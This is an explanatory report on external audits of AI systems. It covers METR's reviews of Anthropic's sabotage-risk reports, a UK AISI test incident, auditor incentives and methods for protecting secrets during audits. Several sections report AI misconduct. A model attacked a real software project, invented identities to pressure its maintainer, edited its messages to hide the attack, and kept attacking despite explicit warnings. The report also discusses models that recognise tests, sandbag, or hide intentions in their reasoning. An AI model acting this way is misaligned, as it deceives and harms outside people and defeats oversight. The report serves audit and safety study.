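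Lindsey also argues for improving the tools further because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of what leads to its answers. Anthropic has published versions of the text-writing tool trained for popular open models, so outsiders can use it on those. They would need Anthropic's permission to use it on Claude.

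## Audits by invitation: who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Outsiders need Anthropic's permission to look inside Claude. A company that gives this permission can choose the auditor, pay for the work, decide what the auditor sees and for how long, and ask to read the report before anyone else.

These terms varied widely in three cooperative audits. In 2021 a hiring company let university researchers read its source code. In 2025 Anthropic let METR, a non-profit research group funded by donations, check its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage anything important. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with some of its safeguards off, and the model attacked a real software project.

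### A hiring company opens its code

pymetrics was a start-up that screened job applicants for employers. Candidates played short computer games, and a model recommended some of them. These were not language models, but the company made a claim that AI developers often make too, that it tested its models for bias and fixed them before anyone used them. It paid for an audit of this claim by four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston.

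As Wilson, Mislove and colleagues explain in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, pymetrics relied on the "four-fifths rule" in US federal guidelines on hiring. The rule compares the shares of applicants selected from different groups:

$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest selection rate of any group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

The ratio of the two groups' recommendation rates should be at least 0.8. If a model recommends 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.84 and the model passes. If it recommends 38 of the women, the ratio is 0.76 and pymetrics would retrain the model. The auditors read the code and concluded that it ran the test as the company had described.

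Critics objected mainly to the audit's narrow scope. It did not establish whether the games predict who will do a job well. A lottery would easily pass the four-fifths rule, because it selects about the same share of every group, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The audit also covered how pymetrics produced its models but not the decisions employers went on to make. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, which examined early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, warns that algorithms will not reliably make hiring fairer without meaningful standards. Without such standards, a company can have an auditor check the claim it is most certain to pass.

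The auditors published their findings on their own website, where *Algorithm Audits* separates their collaborative audits from those done without a company's permission and promises as much transparency as possible about the collaborative ones. The better-known academic account is *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). Four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including co-founder Frida Polli. They knew the system best, and nobody hid their role. But when an auditor and auditee write a paper together, readers can't easily tell whose judgement they are reading, so the white paper by the Northeastern team alone is better evidence.

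### What METR saw

METR's audit checked an argument rather than software. Anthropic had written a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by weakening safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. No law required the report. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe it as practice for obligations that the company's own safety policy might later impose.

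METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the audit worked. The audit took about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the complete risk report, a draft of a second review by an internal team, samples from earlier tests of the models, and the evidence behind an internal ruling on how autonomous Claude Opus 4 was. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

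METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR had interviewed one by the time it published. Their account broadly matched the company's answers, which is mildly reassuring but weak evidence.

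The checklist did lead to one important correction. A model that loses reward for suspicious-looking reasoning may learn to hide what it intends, so anyone who monitors the reasoning needs to know how the model was trained. Anthropic first answered that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic later published some of this information itself.

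METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, although its own view of the model's abilities partly depended on them.

Overall, METR agreed that the risk was low. It listed three significant disagreements with the reasoning:

- A model could pursue bad aims "instinctively", without ever writing about them.
- Claude Opus 4 might recognise tests without mentioning it, so its good behaviour in tests was weaker evidence than Anthropic thought.
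- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the points by changing its report. Cooperative audits are meant to prompt such changes, but readers of the final version have to take METR's word that the list shrank because Anthropic improved its report, not because METR softened its criticism.

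### Who decided what to cut

Anthropic decided which passages to remove from the public report and asked METR, which could compare the full and public versions, to comment publicly on the choices. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. The cuts were small and covered how Anthropic filters data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from each other, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the missing details could help competitors or people who wanted to misuse the models.

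METR thought the only cuts that mattered to its conclusions were the figures and details comparing Claude Opus 4 with the models before and after it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of what it had shared on this subject. Readers still can't check the figures, but they know that the figures exist and that an outsider who saw them thought the cuts were reasonable.

METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic also read the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR considered this check reasonable because it had seen sensitive material. It had an informal understanding that Anthropic would look for leaked secrets and would not seek to approve the conclusions. Such an understanding is hard to enforce, and later reviews stated their terms more bluntly.

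### The reviews of 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March, and again had the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research and development. Here too it published an original and an updated review, and it promised another if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinions. Reviewers usually see a draft, so without such a promise a company could change the text after the reviewer had endorsed it.

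Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less evidence for their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal report and call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to cut any part, but it cut nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

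METR also agreed to investigate four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic promised METR wide access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

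The investigation was useful before METR had read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. While assembling the material for METR, it found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic has also withdrawn part of its first explanation. In July it had written that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were simulated. After a closer study, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

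### A test that reached real people

AISI gets access to new models under voluntary agreements with developers, as CTech reported. The institute had to investigate one of its own audits for its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026.

The test was a "cyber range", a simulated computer network in which a model has to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran two such ranges 122 times with seven models. To measure what a capable attacker could achieve, it gave the models open internet access and, as a trusted partner of the developers, switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

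AISI counted 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. In another case, a member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

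On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

AISI lists its own mistakes. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route. AISI had not told the models to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary before. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

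An auditor with deep access has duties to people outside the test as well as to the company and the public. The researchers who ran fake accounts on X never let those accounts post, and an auditor who removes a model's safeguards needs much stronger limits. AISI now requires a reason for any internet access and checks that tasks are solvable. It is also building monitoring that can block an action during a test. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties before publishing, and it is searching its older tests for similar behaviour.

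Companies' own tests need the same care. All four incidents that METR is investigating happened in tests that one outside partner had built for Anthropic, where a configuration error had left internet access open. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is sensible after such incidents, but it also gives the company more say in who may test its models.

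### Two reports on one incident

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on 23 October 2026. They had worked closely together and agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts while a larger group read redacted ones.

AISI's researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*:

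1. They stopped the recorded run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and took the summary of its work so far. Models on long tasks often work from such summaries.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary, with another program inventing the responses of the outside world so that nothing real could happen.
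4. Separately, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. (By Wilson's formula, that is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 30%.)

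Five of the six other models in the comparison also attacked often in situations where their answers to the researchers indicated that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic had suggested better training in its study of the four other incidents. Järviniemi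 and colleagues think that some of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5 may occur because newer models more often suspect a test and behave accordingly.

A company would prefer the first explanation. AISI also had an interest in the outcome, because finding the model at fault would shift blame away from the test set-up. These interests don't show that anyone was wrong, but they are a good reason for an independent review, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for that purpose.

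The institute has since moved some tests into complete simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of that model in which a language model generated every response from the outside world. Simulation protects bystanders but can make results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

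### Four levels of assurance

Because the Northeastern team, METR and AISI all did "external audits", a reader could easily give their findings equal weight. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
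| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More direct checks and fewer assumptions | The same, with more confidence that no subtle error has slipped through | Not yet feasible |
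| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deliberate deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Most of the difficulty at AAL-4, the top level, is in proving that nothing is missing. An auditor can check the documents a company hands over, but to rule out deception it must also establish that the company has no second set of test results, undisclosed training run or stronger model in internal use. In 2025, METR could not verify one estimate of computing power. An AAL-4 auditor would have to verify many such numbers at a company that might be trying to mislead it.

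Audits are also difficult because a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Too few people have the expertise to carry out audits, and auditors lack secure ways to examine the most sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research on these methods, and the leading companies to try them early.

The scale measures confidence in an audit's result, not safety. A company could fail an AAL-2 audit, and that result would be more reliable than a pass at AAL-1.

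### The auditee pays

In many industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known to be strict may then lose customers, even if nobody asks for a particular result.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. Between 2009 and 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state's regulator. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and re-measured some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and these factories polluted less.

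The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment alone mattered. Re-measuring also works better for smoke than for a judgement such as "the risk of sabotage is very low". Still, the experiment shows that changing how auditors get work and pay can change what they report.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for AI audits. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for the most convenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent exploration of other ways to pay auditors.

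A central fund like the one in Gujarat could pay auditors. Governments can also pay, as Britain does for AISI, but political pressure can then replace commercial pressure. Insurers could pay because they need to know the risks they cover, though they would care most about harms that lead to claims. An auditor can depend on a company for access as much as for money. METR's donations mean it doesn't have to bill Anthropic, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for the next review.

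Some of the proposal's authors have conflicts of interest themselves. They work for METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models, or for a company that insures AI, and all three organizations would have more work if auditing spread. The paper lists these affiliations on its first page, and it proposes that auditors disclose theirs too.

### Who audits the auditors

Nobody needs a licence to call themselves an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a company could not present a friendly consultant as an expert. They want it overseen by a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its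 standards. They also suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the quality of audits.

Accreditation would matter most for audits that need a company's cooperation. It would probably do harm if companies could use it to dismiss unaccredited auditors. The journalists who tested chatbots on the news and the researchers who measured Copilot's refusals had no accreditation and did not need it for their findings.

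### Why companies want control, and why critics object

Companies have good reasons to limit an audit. Some details would help attackers or competitors, which is why METR accepted a review before publication. Auditors make factual mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues think a company should have a formal chance to correct them. A company may need time to repair a weakness before the public reads about it. After July 2026 it can also reasonably ask whether a tester will keep the model contained.

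A company that agrees to a voluntary audit also spends money and staff time that its rivals can save by declining. Wilson and colleagues wanted audits to be constructive partly to give companies more reason to take part. Companies would soon stop inviting auditors if every audit led to a hostile report.

If companies can veto publication, the reports they allow can mislead the public as a group, even if each one is completely honest. Suppose that auditors find a serious problem in 30 of 100 audits and companies block half of those 30 reports. The public sees 85 reports, 15 of which describe a serious problem, and concludes that the rate is about 18% rather than 30%. A public register that listed each audit when it began would at least let outsiders count the missing reports.

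Companies can also refuse the next test. On 9 September 2026, five weeks after AISI published its incident report, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. The timing does not prove a connection, and Anthropic cooperated closely on the October analysis. But an institute that relies on voluntary access may lose access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing report, so it may write more cautiously. Legal duties to admit auditors would reduce this pressure.

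METR's record is some evidence that an invited auditor can be critical. It published its disagreements, disclosed Anthropic's veto, and noted when its access was limited. Anthropic says its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the four incidents. In such a case, an imperfect outside check is worth having, as long as readers know the terms on which it was done.

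### Reading an audit report

Anyone who reads a report on a cooperative audit can look for five things:

- Access: what did the auditors examine themselves, and what did they accept because the company told them? A review of one document cannot be better than the document.
- Time: how long did they have, who could end the work, and has the system changed since?
- Payment: who paid, did the fee depend on the result, and does the auditor need the company's goodwill for its next job?
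- Right to publish: could the company veto, delay or edit the report, and do the auditors state what it changed?
- Redactions: does the public version mark each cut, and has someone independent who read the full text said whether the missing parts affect the conclusions?

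## Protecting trade secrets during an audit

METR had seen material that Anthropic wanted to keep secret, so it let Anthropic read its reviews before publication. Auditors have less need to do this if they can test a model without seeing its secrets. Several methods, from locked rooms to cryptography, are meant to make such testing possible, and each protects something different.

### What an audit can expose

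A developer's most valuable secret is usually its model's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost and can train the model further to remove its safeguards. Companies also want to protect their training data and methods from competitors, and details of their filters from attackers. Users' conversations with the model are also private.

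| Type of audit | What may leak |
|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Private details in users' conversations |
| Crowd-sourced, scraping, agent | Little that customers can't already see, but the company receives the auditor's questions |
| Code | Methods, settings, security weaknesses |
| Tests of model internals | Weights, or enough information to reconstruct some of them |
| Review of company records | Training data, internal test results, plans |

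Even queries can reveal part of a model if the API returns more than text. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, with only a customer's access, used word probability data from the API to recover the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The last layer is only a small part of a model.

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) ranks auditors' access on seven levels, from checklists about a company's procedures to full white-box access. It recommends internal auditors for the top level, which keeps trade secrets inside the company but means the audit is not independent. Casper and colleagues would give outside auditors that access too, with safeguards.

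### The auditor's own secrets

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, even by accident if logs of the test end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, and another that found that leaks raise scores, especially in larger models.

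An auditor who tests a model through a company's API sends the company every question in readable form. The company can promise not to store the questions, but the auditor usually can't check. The auditor could keep the questions private by running the model on their own computers, but then the company would have to hand over the model's weights.

Keeping test questions secret also has a drawback, which is that outsiders can't judge whether the questions are fair, as anyone can with the broadcasters' 30 questions about the news. Auditors can publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest secret for testing later models.

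### Contracts, third parties and locked rooms

The simplest protection is a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors have long worked under such agreements, along with training in handling secrets and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

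But a company can't undo a leak, even if a contract lets it punish whoever was responsible. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers who accepted a licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

Frank Pasquale proposed limiting the number of people who see a company's secrets by disclosing them to a trusted third party, which publishes only its conclusions. A government institute can be that third party. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unpublished prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. The public then has to trust the institute's judgement, and the institute becomes a target for theft.

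Companies can also keep the material on their premises and have auditors examine it there. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call on-site evaluation the preferred format for AI but "currently unfeasible".

In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it over copyright inspect its training data in a secured room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. The lawyers could not bring phones or cameras.

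In the New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI provided computers on which the newspaper's experts could search the data. The newspaper's lawyers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased a large part of the experts' results in November 2024, though they did not think it was deliberate. OpenAI denied destroying evidence and blamed a settings change the newspaper had requested. Auditors who work on a company's computers also risk losing their results, and a ban on copying makes it hard to keep a backup.

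Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a stricter agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. They would then have to trust the summary, which is a problem if the company supplies the AI system.

### Running tests without copying the model

Casper and colleagues describe one way to give auditors de facto white-box access, which lets them test a model without copying its weights. The company gives the auditors a mock model that works like the real one but contains no secrets. The auditors write and debug their test on the mock, then the company runs it on the real model and gives them the results. OpenMined, a non-profit, has built free software called PySyft for this kind of exchange. As *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) explains, a researcher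 proposes a question, the model's owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer.

The results themselves can give away the weights, however. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$:

$$y = Wx.$$

An auditor who sees both $x$ and $y$ for enough different inputs can find $W$ by solving simultaneous equations. If $x$ contains 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent examples are enough. Each token supplies one example, so a few pages of text might do. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a company can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection.

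This kind of access already works for very large models because the models stay on the company's computers. For example, OpenAI's service for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 let customers train a model whose weights they never saw. But the auditor has to trust that the company ran the test on the right model, and the company can usually read the test.

### Adding noise to protect users

Some audits need data about a company's users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed a way for a platform to answer an auditor's questions while revealing very little about any one person (*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest*, 2023). They have not tried it on a real platform.

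Their method uses differential privacy. A procedure $M$ that turns a database into a result is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in S].$$

One person's presence in the data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is about 1.11 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

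Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a platform considers an engineering job advertisement more relevant to men than to equally qualified women (the numbers are invented):

1. The auditor recruits volunteers, records their gender and qualifications, and uploads the list and the advertisement.
2. The platform's algorithm scores how relevant the advertisement is to each person. The platform keeps factors such as the time of day the same for everyone.
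3. The platform counts how many people in each group received each score. Of 1,000 qualified women, 300 received the top score.
4. The platform adds random noise to every count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise averages 10 people in either direction, so the platform might report 309 women.
5. The auditor compares 30.9% with the figure for qualified men.

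Noise of 10 people changes the share by one percentage point in a group of 1,000, but by 20 points in a group of 50. The auditor therefore needs more volunteers. Let $|A|$ be the number of groups, $|Y|$ the number of possible scores, $\alpha$ the largest acceptable gap between groups and $\delta$ the permitted chance of a wrong result. Without noise, the number of qualified people needed in each group is

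$$n \ge \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta},$$

and with noise it is

$$n \ge \frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta}.$$

For two groups, ten scores, a gap of 10 percentage points and a 5% chance of error, this gives a sample size of 1,337 people without noise and 5,673 with it. Most of the increase comes from dividing the permitted error equally between sampling and noise, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many people. Imana and colleagues prove that the increase is at most 6.34-fold if $\varepsilon > \alpha/2$.

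Querying data on the same people again does not solve the problem, because each query reveals a little more about them. Ten queries with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 1$, which allows a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.11. To keep the total at 0.1, the platform would need $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per query, and the noise would average 100 people. By the same calculation, the auditor would then need about 24,000 people in each group.

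The noise protects users, and the algorithm stays secret because the platform returns only totals. The auditor still has to trust the platform to use the same algorithm in the audit as in its live product. Imana and colleagues expect legal penalties to discourage cheating. They cite Volkswagen, which paid heavily for evading emissions rules, but the company had cheated for years before regulators caught it.

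This method works the same way for models of any size. An AI company could, for example, use it to report how often its chatbot refuses questions from different groups of users. It would not help an auditor who needs to read the conversations.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip uses secret numbers from the factory to sign a list of digital fingerprints of the software it is running. Each party checks this signed list, called an attestation, before sending anything into the enclave. If one line of the software has changed, the fingerprint no longer matches.

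In principle, a company can put its model into a secure enclave and an auditor can add the test questions, without either seeing what the other has sent. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of this by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic. The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code, even though they were all on the same call. The researcher could also see the model's structure, which a company might not accept for a secret model.

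Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues added a public record in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Their enclave signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score. Users can later receive signed confirmation that their answer came from the model with that score. This would solve the problem of API sellers secretly substituting a cheaper model.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors, so Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, had to be compressed to fit in the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). It also cost about 48 times as much to run, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Enclaves on GPUs are far more efficient, with a slowdown of less than 5% according to Nvidia.

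In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran in an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff graded the answers, which Google could not see. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

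As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out, the 2024 pilot had not shown that two organisations would trust an enclave with material they really wanted to hide. The 2026 trial did show this, but AVERI had to trust Google a great deal:

- Some of Google's code for running the model was secret, so AVERI could not confirm that all of it was unable to send the questions out.
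- Outsiders could not rebuild one part of the system software to check that its fingerprint was right.
- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

Trask and colleagues disclose all three problems. They explain that an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against the user. In this trial, the cloud provider was also the company under audit, so an independent provider would have made the result more convincing.

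Enclaves also have security holes. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the computer, which a cloud provider has.

Nobody seems to have run a private test like this on one of the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU holds 80, so the weights alone would need at least 13 of them. The enclave would have to cover all the GPUs and the connections between them, and the timing of their messages could reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next goal.

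### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics, so the auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware manufacturer, as they would with an enclave. The company publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes its weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. An auditor can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

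For language models, such proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, an existing method, on Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. At that speed, one machine would need four and a half days to prove 1,000 answers. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks only a sample of the calculation and reveals some of the weights.

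*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), however, presents a system designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Its proofs stay the same size and take the same time to check however large the model is. This helps the auditor, but the company still has to produce the proofs, which takes the most computation. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once, which shortens the wait, though the machines still have to do the computation.

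Proofs are already practical for much simpler models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports proofs in less than a second for small models that work on tables of data. A bank could use such a model to score loan applications.

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover training. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes ZKAUDIT, which proves that a company trained a model on a particular dataset and then lets an auditor check properties of the data without seeing it. It works for an image recogniser and recommendation models. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computation needed to prove training for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up separately measured operations instead of timing a complete run.

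Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs do not keep the test questions secret from the company, because the company has to run the model on them. If the company commits to its weights before it sees the questions, it can't change the model for that test, but it can still train the next model on the questions. A proof also doesn't show whether the questions were good. Nor does it show whether the public uses the same model, unless the company also supplies a proof with the answers it gives the public.

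### Is secrecy an excuse?

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate the need for secrecy. In 2021 Google told EU lawmakers that there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The same year, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said that an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required it to protect privacy. The Commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

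But Facebook had also seen research access go badly wrong. An academic used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Stolen model weights could do more damage, since nobody can take them back and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their model weights and their users' privacy, but a company that refuses access should have to say which secret is at risk and why a safer kind of access would not protect it. It can run the auditor's test on its own servers without handing over a copy of the weights, and it can share totals with added noise without releasing users' conversations. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire.

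Either someone independent has to see the disputed material to judge the reasons for withholding it, as METR did with the material Anthropic cut, or a law has to set the rules for confidentiality.

The technical methods also cover only questions that a computer can answer. To find out why a company released a model despite a warning from its own staff, an auditor has to read internal messages and interview people. In that case, the company's main protection is still a confidentiality agreement.

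## Audits compelled by law: the EU and New York City

When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026, the institute could not require it to, because it tests models under voluntary agreements. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can test the models itself and fine a company that refuses. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, so there is a longer record of how companies respond to its law.

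### What the Commission can demand

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers.

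The Office starts with written questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because without reliable answers the Office cannot judge whether a company meets its obligations. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out two situations in which the Office can go further and evaluate the model:

- The company's answers are not enough to establish whether it complies with the Act.
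- The Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

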